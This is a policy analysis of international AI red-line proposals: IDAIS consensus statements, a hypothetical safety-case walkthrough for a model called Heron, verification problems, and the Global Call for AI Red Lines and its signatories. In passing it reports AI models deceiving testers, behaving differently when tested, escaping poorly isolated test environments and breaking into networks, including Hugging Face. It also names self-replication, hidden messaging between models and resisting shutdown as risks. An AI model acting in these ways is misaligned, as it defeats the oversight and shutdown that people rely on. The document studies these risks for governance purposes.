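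The signatories at both meetings also asked for a third of AI research spending to go to safety. At Oxford, they proposed this as a minimum for leading developers and asked government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research in at least the same proportion. The target would be hard to enforce because a company could approach it by relabelling work it would have done anyway. For example, training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it safer, but also makes it a better product.

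### The Venice framework

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which the scientists signed in Venice, contains the most complete plan, in three parts.

The signatories called the first part emergency preparedness. Each state would have an authority able to detect AI incidents and respond to them. An international body would bring these authorities together and ensure that every state adopted a minimum set of measures, including registration and "tripwires" (events that set off a response agreed in advance). The authorities would also write a joint contingency plan. The signatories wanted states to start this work even if they disagreed about when dangerous systems would arrive.

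The second part, the safety assurance framework, would require developers to show their national authority that their systems will not cross red lines such as those in the Beijing statement. Limited testing would be enough for a system below an early-warning threshold, but a developer would have to submit a safety case before releasing one above it. The signatories defined a safety case as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the system's design is safe. They thought that tests alone could reveal a danger but were too coarse to guarantee a model's safety.

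They said states "should" require regular testing and independent audits before release. They were more tentative about the framework's only outright veto, saying states "could" require independent experts to approve a safety case before the developer continues training or releases the system.

The third part is money for research into verification, meaning ways for one party to check another's claims without relying on its word. The signatories proposed a series of global funds. They no longer named a share of one third, asking only that the funds grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development. The methods they listed were outside audits, software that records what a developer has done, and mechanisms in the AI chips themselves. Governments would first use these to check developers at home and later, perhaps, to check each other.

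Market access, the main sanction in Beijing, survived in Venice only as an example of how states might enforce the standards on each other.

### An imagined model

Suppose a company in country A plans to train a model called Heron. Country A has adopted the whole Venice framework, including the optional veto. Its experts have set an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, which a model reaches by breaking into 10 of 40 simulated company networks without human help. The names and numbers are invented, and the signatories left many of the details open.

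1. The company registers the training run with A's safety authority. The authority records it but does not have to approve it. The international body has set the minimum that A's register must cover.
2. The company tests Heron during training, as A's law requires. Halfway through, Heron breaks into 4 of the 40 networks. If it stayed at that level, the company would need only limited testing and the usual audit before release.
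3. Near the end of training, Heron breaks into 17 networks and so passes the threshold. It has not necessarily crossed the Beijing line on cyberattacks, because the simulated networks have no defenders. But the company must now stop training until independent experts approve a safety case. Without the optional veto, it could carry on, and it would have to produce the safety case only before release.
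4. The company writes the safety case. It argues that Heron cannot get through a defended network and that filters block requests for help with hacking. It puts the chance of a serious attack in the first year below 1 in 10,000. It also describes its own organisation, including whether managers lose their bonuses when a release is late.
5. Auditors check these claims, with access to the company's staff, systems and records. They discover that the company gave Heron only an hour for each network. When they allow it a day, it breaks into 26. The experts reject the safety case. The company then limits Heron to vetted customers, adds monitoring and submits a new case, which the experts accept.
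6. After release, automatic checks test whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold. One assumption is that Heron never has an administrator's rights over a customer's network. When a customer grants it those rights, the check shuts that copy down, and the company reports the incident to A's authority.
7. Country B has to decide whether to admit Heron. If it recognises A's framework as equivalent to its own, it accepts A's approval. If A's rules fall short of the global standard, B may close its market.

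A's authority or experts working under A's law make almost every binding decision in this story. The international body sets minimum standards but has no vote on Heron. That is a serious weakness if A's government wants Heron for its own intelligence service or fears that a rival will release a similar model first. The signatories also did not specify who chooses the experts, who pays the auditors, or who may change the threshold.

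Enforcement is harder if Heron crosses the red line while still in the laboratory. The company could not honestly make a successful safety case, so it could not release the system. But the dangerous system would already exist, and the Venice signatories did not repeat the Oxford demand to shut down every copy. They presumably meant the tripwires and contingency plans to cover this, but nobody has written the document that would settle the most urgent decision, what to do with the system.

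### Verifiable red lines

The Shanghai scientists worried more specifically that an AI system might deceive the people testing it. Their consensus statement, which *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) dates to 25 July 2025, covers how to keep advanced AI aligned with human intentions and under human control. According to the summary on the series' site, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, they made three demands. Developers should have to test their systems rigorously, let testers attack them to find weaknesses, and monitor them before and after release. The international community should set "global verifiable red lines" and have a body to coordinate standards and verification. Researchers should develop systems that are safe by design, instead of adding safeguards to a finished system.

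The red lines in this summary, which Concordia AI calls "behavioral", are actions that AI must never take. Most of the Beijing lines had restricted what a system is able to do. Behavioral lines are easier to check in one respect, because an action can leave evidence for outsiders to examine. But that evidence comes too late to prevent the first breach, and the Shanghai scientists worried that systems could escape human control before anyone responded.

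Safety by design is the demand that best fits the scientists' diagnosis. More tests of the same kind would not catch a system that can recognise them, so a regulator needs evidence from how the developer built the system. But nobody knows how to build a leading general-purpose model that is safe by design, which may be why the scientists asked for tests and monitoring straight away and for research into safe design.

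That same week the Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of the meeting's hosts, and Concordia AI published a framework with red lines and early-warning indicators in seven areas, including cyberattacks, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. An accompanying report gave results for 18 leading models tested against them. This shows that researchers can turn the terms used in the statements into measurements. It does not amount to the Venice process, because the laboratory helped to set the levels itself and had no power over the developers of the other models.

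### London's turn to criminals and terrorists

The London declaration still includes thresholds, but of a different sort. Its signatories wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. They added that such delays need not be permanent, so a developer that reached a threshold would have to fix the problems testers found before release, but would not have to give the capability up. Tsinghua University published the declaration in English and in an official Chinese translation, and the phrase "red line" appears in neither. The declaration also does not mention registration, safety cases or market access.

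They wanted to write these thresholds into a "legal compact" rather than rely on voluntary commitments alone, which is stronger than anything most developers have accepted. They did not say who the parties would be. A contract between a government and a company would be much easier to arrange than a treaty between the United States and China, but it would do much less to reassure either country about the other.

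Under the rest of the cyber section, developers would give trusted defenders early access to a powerful model so that they could repair software before attackers got it. Developers would also verify the identity of anyone using the most dangerous models. Governments would help hospitals, power grids and water systems withstand attacks. For biology, the signatories wanted oversight in tiers, like the biosafety levels that require stricter precautions in laboratories handling more dangerous germs. The authorities would get early access to the riskiest systems so that developers would not be the only ones assessing them. Companies that make DNA to order would have to screen customers' requests.

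Identity checks can't protect a model whose weights anyone can download. For those models, the London signatories proposed removing dangerous biological material from the training data. They conceded that this would slow the spread of dangerous knowledge but not stop it for good. DNA screening works whatever model a terrorist has used, because it applies when someone tries to turn a design into a physical sample.

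Under the Beijing statement, no AI system should be able to carry out damaging cyberattacks autonomously. The signatories in London accepted that some systems already had such skills, and they asked developers to control who could use them. They did not say they had dropped the earlier limit, but their recommendations make sense only if such systems are going to exist.

One explanation for the turn is a change in AI capabilities. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (2026) reports that Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, ten days before the meeting, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. The London signatories wrote that frontier systems could do this in "every major operating system and browser", so they may well have had that model in mind.

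Another explanation is that terrorism and crime are easier subjects for both Washington and Beijing. A text about non-state actors contains no accusation against either government, and each could carry out nearly all of the London measures at home without letting the other inspect anything. The official Chinese translation defines non-state actors as those who act without a government's authorisation. The English footnote refers to individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and ability to misuse AI. A hacking group that secretly works for a government would fall outside the Chinese definition but arguably inside the English one.

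There is some evidence against this second explanation. Chinese leaders have talked publicly about controlling AI, which they would presumably avoid if loss of control were too awkward a subject for Beijing. Premier Li Qiang argued in Shanghai in July 2025 that humanity should always control AI. A year later President Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control", in a speech quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American institute that wants a halt to the most advanced AI development, compiled the memo to show that China is willing to cooperate, so its selection favors that view, although the quoted words are Xi's own.

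New capabilities better explain why the scientists chose cyberattacks as a subject, but not why they dropped verification between states, which appeared in both the Venice and Shanghai statements. A system that can attack a power grid is a reason to want more verification. The diplomatic explanation fits the omission of verification better, though it remains a guess about motives. At least two of the scientists remained interested in international oversight. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Bengio and Hinton joined about 400 researchers in asking for an international body to oversee containment standards and keep a registry of incidents.

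Like the London forecast about non-state actors with minimal capacity, a statement in August by more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned of wider misuse. It said AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread "in the coming months" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats*, 2026). But the best-known incidents of the year did not involve minimal capacity. *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (Karadeglija, 2026) lists break-ins by models belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, several of them during the companies' own tests. These incidents support only half of the London forecast, because they show that the capability exists but not that it has reached small groups of criminals.

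### Can a developer put a number on safety?

The Venice signatories wanted safety cases to be quantitative, as they are in other dangerous industries. But it is probably not possible today to give a convincing number for the most capable AI systems.

Suppose a regulator will tolerate a catastrophic failure in at most one request in a million. If a system fails with probability *p* on each request, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that *p* is below one in a million, the developer needs about three million tests without a failure. A popular service would need a lower failure rate, because at 100 million requests a day, one failure in a million means 100 catastrophes a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a trillion, the developer would need about three trillion tests without a failure.

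The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. If a system behaves differently when it detects a test, that assumption fails and no number of tests is enough. Nuclear engineers avoid the problem by combining the known failure rates of pumps and valves with well-understood physics, but an AI model has no comparable parts.

Researchers have not settled on a substitute. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists system safety assessment, loss-of-control risk assessment and verification as subjects for research. Mathematical proof, which the Beijing signatories mentioned, works for much narrower objects. Concordia AI describes a Shanghai AI Laboratory project that applies it to code written by AI agents, but proving that the code is correct provides little evidence of what the agent will do next.

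A defender of the Venice framework can reply that a safety case is useful even without a trustworthy number, because the developer has to write down its assumptions. In the summer's break-ins, according to the scientists' October letter, models escaped from test environments that the companies had not isolated well enough. A safety case for those tests would have had to claim that the models could not reach the outside world, and an auditor could have checked that claim in advance. This reply is persuasive, but it only shows the value of a structured argument that experts can criticise, which is less than the guarantee the signatories asked for.

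### Checking a rival without learning its secrets

If national authorities make the decisions, other countries need a way to check that those authorities are doing their job. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) points out that company statements alone can't show this, and proposes three levels of verification: reviewing what developers have promised, checking how their systems behave, and technical verification. A foreign government can already do the first two for any model on public sale, by reading the developer's policy and testing the model as a customer. Unreleased models are harder to check, and the most capable ones may stay inside a company for months.

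Many people propose modeling AI inspection on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the comparison fails because nuclear inspectors verify physical things, while AI inspectors would have to verify something closer to cognition. They would have to establish what a system can do and what it would do in circumstances that no test has covered.

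The draft treaty on superintelligence begins with chips, because they are AI's one physical ingredient. Each country would find and register the large clusters of chips on its territory, and the others would have to make sure that it had hidden none. The drafters think this would be especially hard between the United States and China, so they want governments to use their intelligence services to estimate each other's stocks before the treaty takes effect. Counting chips would expose few secrets about AI models, but it would also reveal little about what a declared cluster is doing.

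To check that, inspectors would need closer access to the model, and its owner would fear they might steal it or learn how it attacks computers. The Venice signatories hoped for methods that protect such secrets. In principle, both sides could inspect a sealed computer, load the model and an agreed test onto it, and have it release only the score. The inspectors would then need proof that the owner had loaded the real model, not a weaker one.

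Choosing the test is also difficult. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which deals with promises not to strike first, observes that each side has an incentive to propose conditions it privately knows it can cheat. The paper suggests verifying narrower things as a partial remedy. A device that keeps a weapon inside a boundary only has to track the weapon's location, whereas one that recognises a first strike has to make a complex judgement. Applied to AI, this favours agreements about the location of chips or the size of training runs over agreements about deception or power seeking, but unfortunately most of the Beijing lines are of the second kind.

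Politics may be a bigger obstacle than technology. Until 11 October 2026, the US government was blocking American companies from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for safety testing. Since it hesitated to share unreleased models with a close ally, it is unlikely to let Chinese inspectors examine them soon, even through a sealed computer.

### Would anyone close their market?

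Trade penalties can work when the country imposing them has customers that the offender needs. There is a precedent in aviation, where the United States restricts airlines from countries whose regulators fall below international safety standards. A similar rule for AI would give companies a reason to lobby their own governments for stricter regulation, which is an attractive feature of the Beijing proposal.

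The penalty is weakest against the two countries that matter most. The United States and China have large home markets, and neither would readily let an international audit decide whether its companies may sell abroad. The pressure would have to come from elsewhere, mainly the European Union and other middle powers, which have not agreed on what to enforce. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that their rules cover the proposed red-line domains unevenly, and that none of the provisions it compared dealt with AI systems in autonomous control of critical infrastructure. The European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters in October that the bloc's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems, which does not suggest much interest in a global standard.

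A closed market also does nothing about models that people can download for free, and it may come too late for other models. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, when no sale was involved. To prevent that kind of accident, a government has to regulate what happens inside the laboratory. Foreign customers have little influence there unless they make safe testing a condition of purchase. The Beijing wording would allow them to do so, because the international audit would examine a country's rules on development as well as on sale. But a buyer would have to refuse a better and cheaper product because of how its maker had tested it, and keep refusing while competitors bought it.

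## The 2025 appeal at the United Nations

For each IDAIS statement, a small group meets, negotiates the wording and signs only what every member can accept, so a reader can assume that each signatory agrees with every sentence. In an open appeal, a few organisers write a text general enough for people who disagree about much else, then collect as many signatures as they can. Those signatures are good evidence of how widely people share a concern, but poor evidence of what rules any one signatory would accept.

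The Global Call for AI Red Lines is an open appeal, which Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) described as a petition. Its organisers invite people "of significant standing or achievement" to sign through a form on the website, though the longer list of names includes a parish priest and several secondary-school pupils. The text has fewer than 200 words and names no red line. Below it, the organisers give examples of the red lines they have in mind, but warn that these may not capture every signatory's views. Signatories have therefore asked governments for red lines without endorsing any particular one.

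### The launch and the signatories

Maria Ressa announced the appeal on 22 September 2025, at the meeting that marked the UN's 80th anniversary. According to the press release from the Global Call for AI Red Lines, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society and Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI organised it with the help of 20 partners. The first two are non-profits. CeSIA, based in Paris, advises governments and does technical research, and The Future Society, founded in 2014, works on AI governance. The Center for Human-Compatible AI had also helped to run the first IDAIS meeting.

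About 200 people had signed by then, including 10 Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. By the end of July 2026 the site listed more than 300 prominent people, 11 former heads of state and ministers, more than 90 organisations, and 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award. Those 15 seem to include three people who worked with an organisation that won the Nobel, either the chemical weapons watchdog or the UN's climate panel.

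Many signatories have no connection with AI research, including the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoglu, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the actor Stephen Fry. More surprisingly, dozens of employees of American AI companies signed as individuals, including Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jason Clinton, the head of information security at Anthropic. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not.

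### What the appeal asks for

The signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and to make those lines "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers add that any treaty should include a clear list of prohibitions, an auditable way to verify compliance, and an independent oversight body. Under their plan, the treaty would set common rules so that companies could not avoid them by moving to a more lenient country. National governments would license advanced systems, audit them and punish violations. A technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would check that systems from any company or country complied. This body would be stronger than the one in the Venice statement, which would set minimum standards but not judge particular systems.

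The appeal calls for governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026, but under the organisers' much more modest timetable, they would only be starting to negotiate by then. The organisers hoped that governments would endorse some first red lines at a summit in India in February 2026, and that a UN dialogue in Geneva in July would produce a clearer set. By the end of the year, they hoped that either the General Assembly would pass a resolution welcoming the lines and inviting negotiations, or a group of willing countries would announce talks on a treaty.

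The two can be partly reconciled if "agreement" means a political declaration. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post promoting the appeal on the OECD's AI policy site, describes the aim as an "international political agreement". Governments can conclude a declaration quickly because no parliament has to ratify it, but it would lack the robust enforcement the signatories asked for. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* noted that the letter does not demand concrete next steps, so a government could praise it without taking any specific action.

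### The ten candidate lines

The organisers offer ten examples of red lines. They describe the first six as limits on how people use AI and the last four as limits on how AI behaves.

| Candidate line | What it would forbid | Counterpart in the Oxford or Beijing text |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command | Handing launch authority or critical command decisions to AI | None |
| Autonomous weapons | Weapons that kill people without meaningful human control | None |
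| Mass surveillance | Using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance | None |
| Impersonation | Systems that make users believe they are dealing with a human | None |
| Children's safety | AI-generated sexual abuse material, hidden or manipulative contact with minors | None |
| Mass persuasion | Using persuasion beyond expert human level to manipulate large populations | None |
| Cyberattacks | Uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure | Beijing, which forbids the ability itself |
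| Weapons of mass destruction | Deploying systems that help people develop them | Beijing, with similar wording |
| Self-replication | Systems able to copy or significantly improve themselves without authorisation | Beijing, with similar wording |
| Termination | Systems that people cannot shut down at once after losing control | Oxford's shutdown clause |

The IDAIS signatories therefore left out all six limits on use. The organisers' examples, in turn, omit two of the five Beijing lines, those on power seeking and deceiving regulators. Omitting deception is odd, because the appeal warns that some advanced systems have already behaved deceptively. The appeal also lists mass unemployment among the dangers of AI, but no candidate line deals with it.

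The appeal's red line on cyber agents is weaker than the one in the Beijing statement. It would allow a developer to build an agent capable of taking down a power grid, provided the developer controlled who could access it. The IDAIS signatories in London took much the same approach seven months after the appeal's launch.

The termination line may be much stricter than it looks. The organisers adapted it from the Universal Guidelines for AI, a 2018 civil-society text that requires people to shut down a system once they can no longer control it. Their version bars developers from building any system that people could not shut down immediately. Like Oxford's shutdown clause, this is impossible to satisfy once a model's weights are public, so, read literally, it would forbid publishing powerful open models. Z.ai publishes such models, but its signature is consistent with doing so because signing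 meant endorsing the appeal and not the examples, and so committed signatories to little.

### Whose practice would change

Some of these lines would restrict things that governments already do or want to remain free to do. The candidate line on nuclear command is the easiest for them to accept. The American and Chinese leaders agreed to its core in 2024, although Russia was not a party to their statement. The line goes further than that statement, because it would keep AI out of other "critical command-and-control decisions" as well as the launch itself. Those could include deciding whether a radar signal is an incoming missile.

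Red lines on autonomous weapons and surveillance are harder for the United States to accept. Early in 2026 the Department of War had a $200 million contract with Anthropic that barred the use of its AI for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and the company refused to drop either limit. More than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI then urged their own companies to uphold the same limits. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines present this as progress, and among the companies and their staff it is. The episode also suggests that the American government did not want a supplier to hold it to two of the candidate red lines. A government can reject such a clause without planning to do what it forbids, but it would probably be at least as reluctant to accept the same limit in a treaty. Russia has an even more immediate reason to refuse, because it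 is fighting a war in which both sides are trying to automate their drones.

The organisers point out that all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, adopted a recommendation in 2021 that calls for a ban on mass surveillance. The recommendation is not binding, and the United States was not a member of UNESCO at the time. China and Russia adopted it, yet police in both countries use facial recognition on a large scale. This proposed red line has the widest formal support, but major powers visibly disregard it, which suggests that governments may endorse a red line without intending to observe it.

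China already requires providers of generative AI to demonstrate that their models will not produce prohibited content on sensitive topics. The post on the OECD's site lists this requirement among the rules that already work like prohibitions. It takes the form that advocates of red lines want, because developers must prove something before release, but its purposes include political censorship. Some of the experts who met in London that December to discuss unacceptable risks mentioned "algorithmic censorship" as one way AI systems could steer whole populations. The appeal's supporters have not settled whether the Chinese requirement is a precedent for red lines or a violation of them.

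### Signatures from China

In May 2026, the Global Call for AI Red Lines listed about 290 prominent signatories on its home page and its *Individual Signatories* page. Nine of them (about 3 per cent) work in mainland China, judging by the institutions they gave. Five are at Tsinghua University: Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan, Xianyuan Zhan and Liang Zheng. The others are Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, Huang Tiejun, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, Jie Tang, the founder of Z.ai, and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. Four of about 450 other people listed are at Chinese institutions. At least four of the organisations listed are in mainland China: the two Beijing institutes, Z.ai and the Shanghai AI Research Institute. Nobody on either list of people gave an institution in Russia.

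Most of the appeal's signatories are Western and only nine are Chinese, but those nine are senior figures, and one founded a company that competes with American developers. Most of the nine come from a circle that the dialogues had already reached, and at least four had signed an IDAIS statement before. The appeal widened support much more in Europe and the Americas than in China.

The low share does not prove that Chinese scientists disagree. The organisers are based in Europe and the United States and presumably began with people they knew. Politics may also have kept some away. Audrey Tang, a prominent signatory, is listed as "Taiwan's Cyber Ambassador", and no Chinese official could comfortably sign a list that includes that title. Yet the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN reported the appeal without hostility the next morning, in *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather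 at UN* (2025). Since CGTN broadcasts mainly to foreigners, this shows at most that Beijing did not mind being associated with the idea abroad.

The organisers' later work has the same imbalance. In the six months after the launch, they held six workshops in five countries, with representatives from the European Union, Britain, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada, Denmark and UNESCO. They also mention researchers from leading AI companies in the United States and "the East", but no one from the American or Chinese government.

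### An appeal without agreed lines

The most obvious criticism is that the signatories demand red lines without specifying any. If a red line is something AI must not do, almost any regulation qualifies. A campaigner could propose one against systems that eliminate jobs, or against data centres that use scarce water, and nothing in the appeal would rule it out. Signatories may also have had different rules in mind, so those who care most about children and those who care most about superintelligence could both feel misled once negotiators choose which to adopt.

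The organisers reply that they do not endorse any specific red lines, because scientists and diplomats should define them together. This is reasonable, and Stephen Fry, the chief scientist of OpenAI and a dean at Tsinghua would probably not all have signed a detailed text. But it limits what the organisers can claim. They describe red lines as the measure with the widest support among research institutes, think tanks and independent organisations. That may be true of the general idea, but a negotiator cannot learn from it how much support there is for a particular ban, such as one on autonomous weapons.

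The post on the OECD's site suggests how to turn the idea into a rule. Drafters would describe clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then use specific cases to shrink the grey area between them. The post tries this on power seeking and arrives at an action that leaves the system with a "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". But this replaces the Beijing signatories' "unduly" with "substantially", which nobody has measured either. The post's alternative, a list of special cases, seems more promising.

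The same post acknowledges that developers of many current language models "probably" cannot prove that their systems will stay within a given line. It recommends that they rethink their designs, as the operator of a nuclear plant would have to do if it could not show that a meltdown was sufficiently unlikely. That follows if the burden of proof is on developers, but it would presumably keep most of today's leading models off the market. Such a requirement would be one of the most demanding in AI policy, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that red lines are the least that rival governments can agree on.

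Critics also object that the appeal binds no state. The organisers never claimed that it did, and they point out that states agreed to ban landmines in 1997 and nuclear weapons in 2017 even though the largest military powers refused to join. These precedents support the view that middle powers can write a treaty by themselves, but they give little reason to think it would restrain the countries that matter most, since no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 agreement and the leading AI developers are American and Chinese.

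The organisers also argue that some red lines already exist, but their examples are very different. The European Union's AI Act bans certain uses, including social scoring, while America's AI Action Plan calls for better ways to evaluate AI and sets no limits. Their account of progress since the launch lists Pope Francis among the leaders who have voiced support for binding guardrails, although he died five months before the launch.

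### The Athens Roundtable

The most serious attempt to supply the missing content took place in London on 4 December 2025, at an annual conference called the Athens Roundtable. The Future Society brought together 76 experts from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups for a closed session on unacceptable risks. Staff transcribed the discussions, removed the speakers' names and analysed the results with the help of software. The resulting report covers seven areas:

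- manipulation and children's safety
- loss of control
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- AI control of critical infrastructure
- autonomous weapons and military escalation
- human rights and justice

The Future Society states that the red lines in the report gathered notable support but do not represent full consensus. Some are concrete. One would ban systems that update their own weights in real time, so that their abilities could not change faster than people can monitor them. Another would stop AI from deciding criminal sentences. A third would forbid the release of models able to hide messages to each other in ordinary-looking output. Others are hardly red lines. For example, a right to challenge decisions that AI has influenced is a sensible safeguard, but it gives citizens a protection rather than prohibiting an act.

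Several proposals would also restrict much harmless activity. To prevent an AI system from gathering resources for itself, participants discussed denying advanced models access to large cloud computing services. A company that uses an AI agent to manage its servers would then break a rule meant for rogue systems.

On weapons of mass destruction, several participants preferred to avoid new treaties because they feared that negotiations would produce something weaker than the existing conventions. They proposed asking courts to interpret those conventions as covering AI. On loss of control, participants thought that any universal red line would first require coordination between the United States and China, which they considered currently difficult to secure.

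Only ten weeks after the appeal called for an international agreement within 15 months, experts convened by one of its organisers thought that governments were likely to avoid binding international limits. They broadly agreed that the most workable route was a gradual one, through government purchasing rules, financing conditions, regulation of particular industries and model laws that countries could adapt. They also supported compulsory independent testing before release. These measures are useful, and most need no agreement between Washington and Beijing.

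### Catastrophes and human rights in one text

The appeal lists engineered pandemics in the same sentence as disinformation, unemployment and human rights violations. People who worry mainly about catastrophe might complain that this makes the worst danger easy to miss. In the comments on *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*, the organisers' announcement on the forum LessWrong, one reader was disappointed that the appeal did not mention extinction. Another replied that extinction might still be too vague for such a text, and that the loss of human control the appeal describes is probably what the early stages would look like. Coverage of the Beijing statement had been much blunter. Digital Watch's headline was *Western and Chinese researchers identify ‘red lines’ to prevent AI existential risks*.

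Covering a broad range of concerns has advantages for a campaign. Harm to children is already happening, so politicians have a reason to act that does not depend on forecasts. A government that doubts AI will ever escape control may still want to ban machines that choose whom to kill. These concerns also brought in human rights groups and former statesmen who might have ignored a text about self-replicating software.

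Some of the appeal's red lines would be hard to accept for the governments whose support it most needs. A ban on mass surveillance would require China and Russia, and perhaps the United States, to change how they govern. Every state would be hurt by an engineered pandemic, and none would have to change how it governs to accept a ban on helping to create one. Participants in the London session recognised that red lines based on human rights would have limited reach in a world with many non-democratic states. For the same reason, some doubted whether the UN's talks on autonomous weapons could succeed. The IDAIS scientists avoided the problem by leaving these subjects out, which probably made it easier for the Chinese participants to sign.

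The organisers may be moving in the same direction. They now report that six areas came up "independently" at every one of their workshops: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. Mass surveillance is still among their ten examples but is not one of the six. "Independently" overstates the case, since the London agenda built on the appeal.

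## What a signature from each side shows

The apparent agreement between Chinese and Western scientists on AI red lines has several possible explanations. Experts in both places may have weighed the evidence and reached the same conclusion. The Chinese government may be content for its scientists to take this position. Or the organisers may have invited people who were already worried. The first step in choosing between these explanations is to look at who signed.

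### The count

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* gives names and affiliations for the first four meetings. In the table below, "based in China" refers to where people work, not their nationality. The columns after it sort all the signatories by main job. "Public bodies" include government agencies, intergovernmental organisations and state-backed research institutes such as the Beijing Academy of AI. "Organisers' staff" are only those who work for the Safe AI Forum or FAR.AI.

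| Meeting | Signatories | Based in China | Universities | Public bodies | Companies | Organisers' staff | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | 19 | 4 | 12 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Beijing, 2024 | 24 | 13 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Venice, 2024 | 31 | 11 | 10 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 32 | 15 | 15 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| London, 2026 | 4 named | 2 | 4 | – | – | – | – |

For London, Tsinghua University names the four founders in its announcement and mentions "numerous other prominent AI researchers", so the full total is higher.

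The earlier figures may be slightly low. Another version of the series' site, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, adds the Safe AI Forum's co-founder Conor McGurk to Oxford and Beijing, and Ya-Qin Zhang and the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song to Venice. That would bring the totals to 20 for Oxford, 25 for Beijing and 33 for Venice. However, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, names the same 19 people for Oxford as the earlier count. Some of the listed affiliations also seem to postdate the signatures. The Beijing list describes Geoffrey Hinton as a Nobel laureate, although he won the prize seven months after signing.

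The four full lists contain 106 signatures by 58 people, 25 of them based in China. Six people signed every time: Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, and two of the organisers, Adam Gleave and Fynn Heide. Zhang is a seventh if he signed in Venice. Thirty people signed only once, although 11 of them first signed in Shanghai.

Not everyone who signed a statement helped to write it. Mary Robinson signed the Venice statement, although she arrived after the drafting. Other people took part in a meeting without signing. The organisers of the Shanghai meeting named Zhou Bowen among its prominent participants, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which he directs, co-hosted it. He did not sign the statement, though two of his researchers did. FAR.AI named Kai-Fu Lee among the businessmen at the Beijing meeting, but he is not listed as a signatory of the Beijing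 statement.

Some of the most important developers have nobody on any of the four lists: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft in the West, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Tencent in China. The lists also include no one from a Chinese ministry, an American federal department or Britain's AI Security Institute.

### The Chinese signatories' positions

Yao is the most eminent of the Chinese signatories. He is dean of Tsinghua's College of AI, of its Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which co-hosted the Shanghai meeting. He won the Turing Award for work on the theory of computation rather than machine learning. Tsinghua University describes Zhang, the former Baidu president, as a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a title for people who are not Chinese citizens, so "Chinese scientist" does not necessarily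 mean a Chinese citizen here.

Xue Lan is a public policy scholar who often explains Chinese regulation to foreigners. At a public meeting on Capitol Hill on 30 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders asked him how China controls AI risks. In the transcript, Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), Xue describes a system that acts quickly, accepts gaps and corrects them later. It avoids heavy punishment where a "nudge" may work, except when there is a clear danger to the public. He conceded that the system "still has weaknesses and problems". This approach differs greatly from that of the Beijing statement, which he signed and which requires developers to prove in advance that their systems will not cross a red line. The two are compatible only if the statement's five red lines fall under his exception for clear dangers.

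Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. The site lists her without an affiliation. Her signature adds nothing to the scientific case because she is a diplomat, but she probably knows better than any of the computer scientists what the Chinese government will accept, so her signature is more informative about politics than about AI.

Wei Kai and Hu Naying, who signed in Shanghai, are closer to the state. They work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Wei is also a vice-chair of a standards group, alongside people from the public security ministry's research institute and the national computer emergency centre. Zhou Bowen, who chairs the group, called at its first meeting on 31 March 2026 for "anticipating frontier risks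 in advance" and for countries to explore recognising each other's test results. Both ideas resemble the dialogues' proposals, so the fact that he didn't sign the previous summer is poor evidence that he disagreed.

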